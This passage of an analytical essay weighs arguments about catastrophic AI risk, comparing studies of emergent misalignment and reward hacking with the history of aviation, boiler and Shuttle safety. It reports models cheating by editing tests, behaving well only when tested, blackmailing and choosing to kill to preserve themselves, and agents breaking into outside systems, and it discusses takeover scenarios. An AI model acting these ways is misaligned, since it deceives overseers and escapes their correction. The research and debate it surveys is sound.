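The pessimists expected specifying human values to be a serious obstacle, though they did not predict that machines would fail to understand those values. Specifying them has turned out easier than the pessimists expected, partly because language ability came early. Rob Bensinger of MIRI acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not foreseen systems as fluent as GPT-3 and GPT-4 arriving before AI could match people at science. This weakens the older stories about literal-minded machines. It has little effect on the argument that training can't distinguish a helpful system from one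 whose goal is to look helpful, because both need to understand what people value.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o on code with security holes made it malicious in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced and extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained copies of GPT-4o on insecure code or on 6,000 examples of bad advice in a single field, such as health or car maintenance. They then asked each copy 44 questions on many subjects, including what it would do as ruler of the world.

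An answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. The original model gave misaligned answers 0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for the model trained on insecure code and about 60% for one trained on subtly wrong health advice. Training on correct answers in the same fields did not have this effect.

Reinforcement learning produced the same effect. When a grader rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers, the model became broadly misaligned, although a reward carries much less information than a written example. Its reasoning sometimes described it as playing another character, such as a "bad boy". Among GPT-4o-type models large enough to answer coherently, larger ones generally became more misaligned.

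Pessimists can fairly cite these results, because reinforcing one bad habit produced many others, which fits the claim that developers don't control what motives training strengthens. But optimists can explain the details better. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, and found one feature that is most active on text quoting morally questionable characters. It had become more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model malicious, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them less so.

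Their explanation is that a model learns many characters from human text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it. This is close to Pope's view that models acquire tendencies resembling their data, and to Byrnes's explanation of why current models are mostly nice. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), found that the same training weakens a feature tied to the ordinary assistant character. Restoring that feature brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models in the study.

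Ordinary training could also reverse the misalignment. Wang and colleagues took the model that scored 17.7% and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, and its score fell to 0.1%. Training it instead on a similar amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5%. They warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to remove, and some misbehaviour on a broader set of tests stayed above its original level.

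Another possibility is that the models are partly forgetting their safety training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on human-written answers to chemistry questions. The answers with the most downvotes caused more broad misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some, which would be odd if the models were only learning to be bad. However, Wang and colleagues also ran their bad-advice experiment on a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the normal version, so forgetting is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

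The damage was uneven, and Zhang and colleagues could partly predict where it would appear. One model's average harmlessness score could range from 73 to 99 out of 100 depending on the question. They could account for 20% to 50% of the variation in scores after the harmful training using only a model's internal response to each question before it. The effect surprised researchers in 2025 but was somewhat predictable a year later, which is mildly encouraging for efforts to make AI safe by studying its failures.

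### Cheating that spreads

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend, for instance by editing the tests a program has to pass. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes models trained with reinforcement learning in environments with loopholes. In almost every environment, the models began exploiting the loophole without anyone telling them to. For example, a model that graded its own work found by chance that it could cheat, received a reward, and cheated more often.

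This is close to what Bostrom described. Users no longer write formal success criteria, but developers do when they train models on tasks too numerous for people to grade, and the models find solutions that meet the criteria but miss their purpose. His prediction therefore held for the rewards developers use in training, though not for the instructions users give. This only slightly favours the pessimists, because Pope also expects a system to learn whatever its rewards reinforce.

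The two sides differ more over whether a model that learns to cheat becomes untrustworthy in general. In some experiments it did. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports that models trained on fairly harmless cheating went on to cheat in cases that required causing serious harm and evading oversight. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that reward hacking in the company's production training had led to emergent misalignment. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute studied the same question outside a company's production training in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and, as the title indicates, found the effect to some degree.

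Other experiments found less misalignment. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but it scored 0% on their 44 questions. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a similar test on two other models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, using a large and varied set of coding tasks with loopholes. Both learned to cheat reliably, and GPT-OSS usually wrote something like "let's cheat" first, but neither became egregiously misaligned.

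Together, these experiments suggest that cheating often leads to more cheating and some deception, but only sometimes to open hostility. This moderately supports Byrnes's expectation that models would become less trustworthy as reinforcement learning accounted for more of their behaviour. A model that cheats without malice is still a problem, especially if developers want to use it for safety research they can't easily check.

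### Self-preservation and hidden behaviour

In the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases they think fit their theory that AI systems have alien drives. The list includes Claude Opus 4 blackmailing and scheming, ChatGPT becoming extremely sycophantic after an update, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks. It also includes a hypothetical scenario, constructed by Anthropic, in which several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves.

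In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply that all of this behaviour is distinctly human. They argue that because people flatter, cheat and blackmail, a theory of human drives explains the list better than the pessimists' model does. (All three work at Mechanize, an AI company, and write that its critics tell them their work will destroy the world.) They seem right that nothing on the list looks alien. But the instrumental-goals argument doesn't require alien goals, and a model that kills to keep running behaves as that argument predicts, wherever its goals came from.

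The imitation account also predicts that models will try to preserve themselves. People try hard to stay alive and write stories about machines that do too, and a model trained on those stories may act one out when a scenario resembles them. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could remove such stories from a model's training text and see whether it still tried to preserve itself. Zhang and colleagues mention a 2026 study in which dispositions that models acquired in pretraining still influenced their behaviour after later training, which makes the imitation account more plausible. Because Anthropic built the scenario as a hypothetical, the result shows what models will do in such a situation, but not how often they would do it in normal use.

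Another Anthropic experiment is harder to classify. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* criticises the book for never showing that a capable AI must come to want things, but then describes a report suggesting that this may have begun. Models graded transcripts, and they gave positive grades about 74% of the time when they believed a negative grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, but 3% of the time when they believed a positive grade would. The models apparently changed their grades to spare someone, which looks like acting on a goal that nobody had assigned, although mercy is a goal that most people would share.

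The pessimists' fifth step is that a capable system will behave well while its developers are testing it. Some of these experiments show that good test results can mislead. The model that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat passed their main test and failed others. In a separate experiment, they mixed small amounts of bad data into the training set, and the feature associated with villains became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. One exploit that IBM's models learned was "context-conditional compliance", or obeying a requirement in some contexts and not in others. None of these results involves a model that recognises a test and waits for a better moment. They do make such behaviour easier to imagine, but researchers also used other methods to catch what the main test had missed.

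### Good behaviour in new situations

A year after his 2023 essay, Barnett wrote that he had worded it carelessly and restated his main point. He argued that people had expected an AI to pursue a flawed goal rigidly to its logical extreme, but language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he concedes that GPT-4's good behaviour might conceivably be fake, and that GPT-4 being easy to align doesn't prove that smarter systems will be. He thinks the simpler explanation is that alignment generalizes well, like many other properties of these models.

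Some experimental evidence supports this. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, cites research in which models trained to follow instructions in a narrow domain, such as answering questions in English, also followed programming instructions and instructions in other languages. The essay's explanation is that a model already has a concept of following instructions after pretraining, so training it to act on that concept takes little data. The author also tried to unsettle Claude with unusual ethical dilemmas and found its answers much like those of a trustworthy person, though this is one user's experience.

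These results count against any version of the pessimists' model in which good behaviour breaks down as soon as the situation is unfamiliar. But the pessimists' third step is about situations in which a model gains the option of taking over, and answering in French instead of English gives it no new power. The essay accepts that this is a much larger change, but calls it "at least plausible" that instruction-following would survive it. It also proposes a way to avoid making the change all at once. Developers would train systems to do research tasks that take a person 12 months, then ask them to build a system that people can trust with 24-month tasks, and so on, so that each system has to align only a slightly more capable successor.

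Readers objected that the first system in this series already has to be trustworthy, and that Claude still cheats on programming tasks that take an hour. Developers can often detect this cheating automatically by checking whether Claude changed the tests, but it is much harder to check whether a change to an AI system has made it more obedient or better at evading oversight. One reader recalled an early experiment with human ratings in which a simulated hand learned to look as if it were holding a ball, because the raters couldn't tell the difference. The author answered that a system trained on one-year research tasks would probably behave similarly on similar tasks, and that nobody has given a good reason to be confident that it would scheme instead. That seems a fair reply to someone nearly certain of doom, though it isn't evidence that the plan would work.

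Barnett and colleagues also note that millions of people talk to AI systems every day, often about things that never appeared in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues don't estimate how rarely, which matters because if one conversation in a million involved serious misbehaviour, a billion conversations would produce a thousand cases. Conversations are also becoming a smaller part of what AI does. In July 2026, eight months after their essay, OpenAI agents undergoing a hacking evaluation broke into the company Hugging Face. Low rates of misbehaviour in chat are good evidence that chatbots mostly behave well, but weaker evidence about agents that work for long periods with little supervision.

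### Whether anything could count against the model

Barnett and colleagues mainly object that the pessimists' theory can't be tested. They argue that a theory is functionally unfalsifiable if it makes predictions about superintelligence but none about earlier systems. They don't ask for evidence from an actual unfriendly superintelligence, which would be unreasonable. Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easily developers would make them friendly, and whenever new evidence seemed to go against them, they answered that their theory had always been compatible with it. Commenting on a copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, one reader objected to the insistence that only empirical evidence counts. An argument can be sound before anyone has tested it, but an argument with more uncertain steps needs more checking, and the pessimists' argument has at least five.

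Yudkowsky and Soares answer that language models are "noisy sources of evidence" because developers trained them to imitate people and then to be friendly chatbots, so they would act friendly whatever their goals were. Barnett and colleagues reply with the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Many motives are consistent with sharing food, including a plan to poison everyone, but nobody takes that possibility seriously without specific evidence. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because people know a lot about coworkers' motives from long experience of other people, and nobody has comparable experience of advanced AI.

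The pessimists' reply does hold for the claim that a system has no reason to rebel until it could win. Both sides expect such a system to behave well before then, so its good behaviour can't decide between them. But then misbehaviour in weak systems can't be strong evidence either. Yudkowsky and Soares write that their list of cases looks "just like what the 'alien drives' theory predicts". If those cases raise the probability that the pessimists are right, finding no such cases would have had to lower it.

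Suppose someone is 80% sure that alignment is hard, and thinks there is a 60% chance that models will blackmail people in tests if it is hard and a 30% chance if it is easy. Seeing blackmail should raise her estimate to 89%, and seeing none should lower it to 70%. A pessimist who would have stayed at 80% after seeing no blackmail can't justify moving to 89% after seeing it.

More facts about current models may not lead optimists and pessimists to agree. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the premises behind 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI that guests reached on the Lex Fridman podcast. The two sides disagreed about causes and forecasts, but seldom about present facts. For example, the optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy described current technology in compatible ways, but differed on how fast AI will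 improve and whether people can recover from its failures.

Some possible results would still count against the pessimists' model. Byrnes's version is the easiest to test. If several generations of AI systems received much more reinforcement learning and did not cheat or deceive more than their predecessors, even when nobody appeared to be watching, he would have been wrong about something important.

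Yudkowsky's version is harder to test, but there are many degrees of power between a chatbot and a system that could take over the world. A model that runs a company's servers for a year could already steal, copy itself or lock people out. If models kept passing up larger and larger opportunities of this kind, and tools like the ones OpenAI used found no hidden aims in the models, the claim that training yields unwanted goals would look much weaker. A pessimist could still say that the last step is different from all the earlier ones. That might be true, but it would be an assumption unsupported by the behaviour of any observed system.

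The table sets out the main predictions. For ideas with a long history, the date is that of a work that states them clearly.

| Prediction | Date made | Result so far | Does it separate the two sides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will carry out its instructions literally, with harmful results (Bostrom, Soares) | 2014–2017 | Language models usually do what users mean | Yes, against the older pessimist arguments |
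| Specifying human values will be hard (Soares) | 2016 | GPT-4 judges outcomes roughly as ordinary people do | Partly; it doesn't show that an AI cares about them |
| AI will meet a formal criterion in unintended ways (Bostrom) | 2014 | Models exploited loopholes in almost all of IBM Research's environments | No, both sides expect it |
| Training produces motives that developers did not choose (Yudkowsky) | 2022 | Narrow bad training made models broadly malicious, but in human ways that brief retraining mostly reversed | Weakly; imitation explains the details better |
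| Almost any goal leads a system to preserve itself (Yudkowsky) | 2022 | Models blackmailed, and chose to kill in a constructed scenario | No, imitation of people predicts it too |
| Alignment will generalize well (Barnett, Pope) | 2023 | Instruction-following spreads across tasks and languages, but models still cheat on coding tasks | Partly; none of these tests gave a model much more power |
| More reinforcement learning will make models less trustworthy (Byrnes) | 2025 | Cheating often spreads to deception, and only sometimes to wider hostility | It could, but results are mixed |
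| Good behaviour will fail once a system is able to take over (Yudkowsky) | 2022 | No system has been in that position | Yes, but nobody can test it safely |

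## How technologies were made safe by trial and error

Pessimists worry about a failure that nobody can safely test in advance. Optimists often answer that engineers have made many dangerous machines safe, even though they rarely foresaw how those machines would fail. When some boilers and airliners killed people, engineers worked out why and built better ones.

In trial and error, a system fails, someone notices, investigators find the cause, engineers or regulators change the design or the rules, and the change spreads to every copy of the system. Each repetition removes a cause of failure, so a machine can become safer even if nobody has a complete theory of how it works. The last step matters because a fault fixed at only one airline can still kill another airline's passengers.

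### Airliners

The British de Havilland Comet was the first commercial jet airliner and began carrying passengers in 1952. In January 1954 a Comet broke up in the air near the island of Elba. The airline stopped flying its Comets while engineers made dozens of changes to address suspected causes, then resumed flights in March. Two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples. The two accidents killed 56 people.

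This time the British authorities kept the fleet on the ground until they understood the cause. The navy recovered wreckage from the seabed. Government engineers put a whole fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it to imitate flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the fuselage tore at the corner of an opening in its side. The cause was metal fatigue, in which small cracks grow each time a load stretches the metal. De Havilland strengthened the fuselage, and other manufacturers used the findings in their own jets.

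In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the scientist Michael Nielsen uses the Comet airliner to illustrate what he calls a safety loop. He writes that three Comets crashed in the first year, that sales never recovered, and that rival companies paid close attention and built much safer aircraft.

Airlines kept getting safer for decades. According to a 2014 study by the insurer Allianz, about 40 of every million departures in the United States ended in a fatal accident in 1959, and fewer than 2 did ten years later. The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated the risk to passengers worldwide in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024).

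| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39, halving roughly every nine years. Some of the drop came from better engines, radar and weather forecasts, which engineers would have wanted even if nobody had studied a crash. But governments and airlines also built institutions for each step of the loop.

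In 1926 the United States federal government became responsible for certifying aircraft, licensing pilots and investigating accidents. From 1951, under an international standard, the only purpose of an investigation was to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, which gives people less reason to hide what they know. In 1974 Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board fully independent of the department that regulates aviation, because investigators may have to criticise the regulator. When investigators find a fault, regulators can order every owner of that type of aircraft to fix it.

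A system for reporting near misses took longer to set up. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system that lets airlines learn from such mistakes before they kill anyone. Pilots of any airline can report incidents to it, with some protection from punishment.

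Even in aviation, safety has spread unevenly. Arnold Barnett and Reig Torra found that flying was still dozens of times riskier in the worst-performing group of countries than in the best.

### Boilers and asbestos

Steamboats took much longer to improve. The US Commissioner of Patents counted 233 explosions on American steamboats between 1816 and 1848, which killed more than 2,500 people. Early on, engineers disagreed about the cause, and some blamed explosive gases that formed inside the boiler. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia ran federally funded experiments that ruled out several popular theories and pointed to weak metal, low water and badly managed safety valves.

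In 1838 Congress required steamboat inspections but set no clear standard for a safe boiler, and the explosions continued. A stronger law in 1852 introduced pressure tests, licensed engineers and a federal inspection service. By then steamboats had been exploding for 36 years. The law covered only some of them, and it didn't cover factories. In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. American engineers took another decade to publish the boiler code that most states eventually adopted.

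The boiler record supports the optimists' claim that people can make a dangerous machine safe without understanding it at first. It also shows that knowing the causes of accidents was not enough, because investigators had identified the main ones well before anyone with authority forced owners to act on them.

The harm from asbestos was hard to see. In 1930 Edward Merewether and Charles Price reported that about a quarter of the 363 British asbestos workers they examined had scarred lungs. Britain introduced dust controls the next year, but only for part of the industry. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, usually appears decades after exposure, so companies could sell asbestos for years before its victims fell ill. Britain learned from the failure and banned the last type of asbestos in 1999, but each year of delay had added deaths that the ban could not prevent. Mesothelioma still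 kills more than 2,000 people there each year.

### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011, and two of them killed their crews of seven. Challenger broke up in 1986, on the 25th mission, and Columbia in 2003, on the 113th. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident and wrote *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986) as an appendix to its report.

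Feynman found that people at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight at between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher figures and managers the very low ones. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

If the risk of losing a Shuttle were 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing at least two in 135 flights would be about 39%, compared with less than one in a million if the risk were 1 in 100,000, as managers estimated. Two accidents are enough to rule out the managers' estimate but too few to determine the true rate precisely, since anything from about 1 in 500 to 1 in 20 would fit them reasonably well.

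NASA also had a base rate for rocket failures. A range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the kind that helped lift the Shuttle, and found that 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that with special care the rate might fall below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or ought to be.

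The Shuttle's loss rate was 1 in 67.5, close to the officer's figures. The match is partly luck, because each Shuttle used two solid rockets and Columbia was lost for a reason other than a solid rocket failure. Even so, a rough reference class gave a far more accurate estimate than the managers did by treating their vehicle as an exception.

Before Challenger, NASA's managers could point to 24 successful flights. But even if each flight had carried a 1 in 20 risk of a fatal accident, there would have been a 29% chance of 24 successes in a row. To show with 95% confidence that the risk was below 1 in 100,000, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss. Airlines make that many flights in a few days, which is enough to test a claim of this kind, but the Shuttle could never have flown that many.

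NASA had also received warnings from flights that landed safely. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several missions before one failed on Challenger. In one case the gas had burned a third of the way through a seal, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that the seals were not designed to erode, so the erosion was evidence that something was wrong. Before the Columbia accident, pieces of insulating foam had struck Shuttles on many flights, and managers came to treat this as a maintenance problem. In both cases, people noticed the problem but took each safe landing as a reason not to fix it.

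The Shuttle is a good reason to distrust a very low estimate of risk from people who want to fly, especially when the estimate could not have been tested against any record. Like the thesis students, the managers were too optimistic about their own project. The Shuttle is a weaker argument against detailed models in general, because the working engineers also reasoned from knowledge of this particular vehicle and were roughly right. NASA analysts later reconstructed the risk component by component and put it at about 1 in 10 for the earliest flights and 1 in 90 for the last ones. They had hindsight, but their result suggests that a careful inside view can give a realistic number and that NASA learned over time.

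### What the loop needs

These cases suggest five conditions. The table gives, for each, a case where it was missing or weak.

| Condition | What it requires | Where it was missing or weak |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | People notice the harm soon after it happens | Asbestos, because its victims fell ill decades later |
| Survivable | A failure leaves people able to investigate and try again | None of these cases |
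| Traceable | Investigators can connect the harm to its cause | Social media, because researchers still dispute how much harm it does |
| Repeatable | Many similar systems work in similar conditions | The Space Shuttle, because it flew only 135 times |
| Worth fixing | Someone who can change the system has a reason to | Steamboats, because passengers bore most of the cost |

The historical record can't include a technological failure that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. History therefore can't show how often people survive failures that could kill everyone. The main objection to relying on trial and error for AI is that AI might cause such a failure.

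The conditions also have to hold at the same time. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, investigators quickly suspected that software had pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor. The US regulator reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The regulator estimated internally that, without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, and the two accidents killed 346 people. The failure was visible and traceable, in an industry with more practice at learning from failures than any other, but Boeing and the regulator thought they had time to fix it. They grounded the aircraft and changed the software only after the second crash.

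### The optimists' case

Several AI researchers had applied this reasoning to AI before today's language models existed. In 2019 AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, interviewed people who were relatively optimistic about safety. One of them, Rohin Shah, thought there was about a 90% chance that advanced AI would be safe even without extra work by people who worry about the long-term future. He expected that problems would appear first in weaker systems and that developers would fix them properly instead of hiding them. Because AI Impacts chose people who were optimistic, the interviews show why they were hopeful but not how many researchers agreed.

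The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument at length in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They argue that most harm happens when people deploy a system rather than when a company develops it, so organisations have many chances to test it, restrict it and learn from its mistakes.

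Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. Nobody would give such a robot control of anything important, because organisations test a system on small tasks before they trust it with larger ones. They therefore think a machine that misread its orders catastrophically would have failed many earlier tests.

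That answers the older stories about literal-minded machines well, but it is a weaker answer to the pessimists' claim that a capable system would behave well in small tasks in order to get larger ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss this possibility, which they call a "mere engineering problem", though an important one. They point out that developers can examine the inside of a model, that AI can help detect deception as well as produce it, and that many defences, such as limits on what a system can access, lie outside the model. OpenAI gave some support to the first point when it found the features behind emergent misalignment. These are reasons to think that developers could catch a deceptive system, but they don't come from the history of earlier machines, which did not try to deceive inspectors.

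They also respond to the worry that competition will make companies careless. They argue that steamboat, mining, meatpacking and aviation companies raced to cut corners because others bore the cost of accidents, and that the races ended once regulation made the companies pay. The history of boiler regulation fits this account, although the first law failed and the second came only after decades of explosions.

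Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as their example from AI itself. Waymo was the most cautious of four companies and had the best safety outcomes. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Tesla faces lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause commercial success here. Four companies are too few to establish that, but the threat of losing a licence seems to have mattered. They also note that self-driving cars needed more than two decades of gradual road testing, whereas AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, could learn in hours because losing a game does no harm.

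They don't turn this history into a probability because they think AI risk has no useful reference class and no precise model, so any estimate of it is a personal judgement. Their argument is therefore less of an outside view than it first appears. They use past technologies to show how deployment, liability and regulation work, and expect the same causes to affect AI. The strength of the comparison depends on whether those causes do apply to AI, just as the pessimists' comparison with evolution depends on whether its proposed mechanism applies.

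They also list exceptions. One company could control so many devices that a single failure would be catastrophic, or an AI agent could escape and copy itself. They leave military AI out of their analysis. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that keeping AI under control doesn't seem particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough. They also argue that policymakers should prepare to react quickly to harms nobody can foresee, rather than depend on predicting them.

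Computer security is probably the best precedent in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), because defenders had to learn while attackers were trying to beat them. The paper recalls that early internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage and that 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites. Companies responded with faster patches, automated testing, safer browsers and payments to people who reported flaws. Programs that find flaws far faster than any person have been free to download for years, and defenders have gained more from them than attackers.

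The two authors admit that this transition was painful and that attackers had the advantage for a while. They also say that schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended, and that the US government has been slow to pay for the improvements they recommend. Security experts know how to fix many of these weaknesses, but no one has both the money and a reason to do it.

After AI agents broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, presented their position as a middle ground between cybersecurity experts and AI safety researchers. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* goes further, arguing that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit and that the remedies are less novel too. It accepts that AI could do terrible damage as a tool. Its two authors have spent much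 of their careers examining predictions of environmental catastrophe. They draw their rule from cases they know well, such as nuclear power and climate change, and disclaim any expertise in AI, so the rule is a better reason to look for familiar remedies than to expect them to be enough.

### Which kinds of safety markets supply

Nielsen's essay explains why some of these loops ran quickly and others slowly. He treats safety as something society can supply more or less of. Markets supply it well when a danger harms customers immediately and visibly, as a plane crash does, because frightened passengers stop buying tickets. Companies often anticipate this and make a product fairly safe before selling it. Markets supply safety badly when harm is delayed, spread over many people or hard to measure, or when it falls on someone other than the customer. His examples include asbestos, leaded fuel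 and carbon dioxide.

Fixing a visible danger can create a hidden one. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people. Customers could see this danger, and manufacturers responded by switching to chemicals called CFCs. But CFCs damaged the ozone layer, a problem that took scientists decades to understand and an international treaty to address.

Nielsen thinks AI companies are already in a loop of the first kind. Training on human feedback makes chatbots more pleasant and less offensive, which customers want, so companies invest in it. He expects this to make AI more popular and speed up its development, while dangers that customers can't see get less attention. He compares these dangers to early 20th-century physics, which looked harmless until it led to nuclear weapons. Even if researchers solved alignment completely, he thinks AI might reveal cheap ways to cause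 mass destruction, which some people would use. This worries him more than the possibility that AI will disobey.

This makes him an unusual optimist, since he expects safety to improve only if people deliberately build institutions to provide the kinds of safety that markets neglect. It also limits what the optimists can conclude from the Comet. A company has a strong reason to fix a model that insults its customers or deletes their files, but much less reason to spend money fixing a hidden goal that has not yet harmed anyone, and customers can't tell whether it has done so.

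Nielsen considers a tax on dangerous AI systems equal to the harm they do to everyone else. He thinks it is worth trying for narrow harms such as security flaws, but doubts that anyone could set the rate for larger ones. Governments have struggled to estimate the damage even from carbon dioxide, although they can measure emissions. By his figures, the Obama administration put the damage from a tonne at about $50, the Trump administration at less than $10 and the Biden administration at more than $200. He says the right tax on an AI system able to wipe out humanity would be essentially unlimited.

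## Whether trial and error works when one failure could be final

Investigators could learn from the Comet crashes because each one killed only the people on board, leaving others to study the wreckage. Pessimists reply to the optimists' historical examples that a misaligned AI might leave nobody alive to investigate. In that case, people would have to learn everything they need from systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, and those lessons would have to hold for the first system able to cause one.

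### The first critical try

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try" at a dangerous level of intelligence, because a misaligned system at that level "kills everybody on Earth and then we don't get to try again". His examples of a dangerous system include one that could break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. He accepts that researchers can learn a great deal from weaker systems beforehand. He thinks that with a hundred years and unlimited retries, they would find out which of their ideas work.

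He also expects some problems to stay hidden until late. One is that a system may change its behaviour to look more aligned than it is. He reasons that if researchers know nothing about the order in which problems appear, they should guess that this one comes in the middle, so about half of all alignment problems would first appear after systems had started to deceive people. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee every dangerous one and reproduce it closely enough for the solution to work on the real problem.

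In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing an AI before it can take over to testing a potential dictator. Suppose people want to know whether their colleague Bob would abuse absolute power, so they let him play dictator of a small town. He behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and could still beat him up, so his colleagues learn little about what he would do with an army. Similarly, developers could trick a weak AI into believing that it can take over, and train it not to try. But they would only be testing an AI that can be fooled this way, and the AI that matters can recognise a real opportunity.

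More evidence of the same kind might not help. The two imagine aliens who offer Earth great wealth for an interstellar delivery and will destroy it if the delivery fails. Physicists who knew only Newton's laws would have failed despite an enormous record of correct predictions, because those laws break down near the speed of light. Their only warnings would have been small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. The story shows that a well-tested theory can fail outside the range of its tests, but it doesn't show how often that happens, and Newton's laws were accurate enough to take astronauts to the Moon.

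### Critical tries that go well

Carlsmith (2024) argues in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the Moon landing. They do this by practising where failure does less harm, in conditions similar enough to teach them what they need. He thinks the pessimists' real claim is that AI doesn't allow this kind of practice.

Calling something a "first critical try" doesn't show that it is likely to fail. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, because if the water contained a deadly poison, he would never learn from the mistake. People don't worry about this because poison is so unlikely. Every existential risk rules out a second try after failure by definition, whether failure is likely or not.

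Carlsmith ties the critical try to the moment when AI first gains a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower everyone if it tries. From then on, people's safety depends on what the AI chooses, because they can no longer stop it. They may not notice when that moment comes, and surviving it once doesn't keep them safe if developers go on to build stronger systems. If each system carried a 2% risk, the combined risk from 35 of them would be about 51%.

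| Advantage | What would be enough for takeover | Prospects for avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent acts alone | Achievable, if people and their defences stay strong relative to every single system |
| Coordination | Several agents work together | Harder, because people may need some AI agents to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents seek power separately within a short period | Harder still, because cutting off communication between agents doesn't prevent it |
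| Long-term correlation | Many agents seek power separately over a long period | Easier than the short-term version, because people have time to correct each case |

When a takeover requires several AI systems to join, its probability depends heavily on how independently they choose. Suppose it requires four, and each has a 10% chance of joining. If they choose independently, the chance that all four join is 1 in 10,000. If they are copies of one model and share its flaws, the chance could be close to 10%. Yudkowsky and Soares add that any scheme for superintelligences to police one another also has to work the first time.

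Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any single AI from ever gaining this advantage. Several systems would then have to fail together before a failure became final, though some danger would remain.

### What weaker systems can teach

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to develop training on human feedback, answered Yudkowsky in 2022 in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but not that they can learn little about it from earlier experiments and failures. He thought Yudkowsky often treated the two claims as one. In his view, researchers can study small versions of the failures they fear and use them to improve their methods, as in ordinary research. He thought the greater difficulty was institutional, because nothing forces a company to solve the problem before it builds a stronger system,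 and the company has no clear way to know which experiments resemble the real danger.

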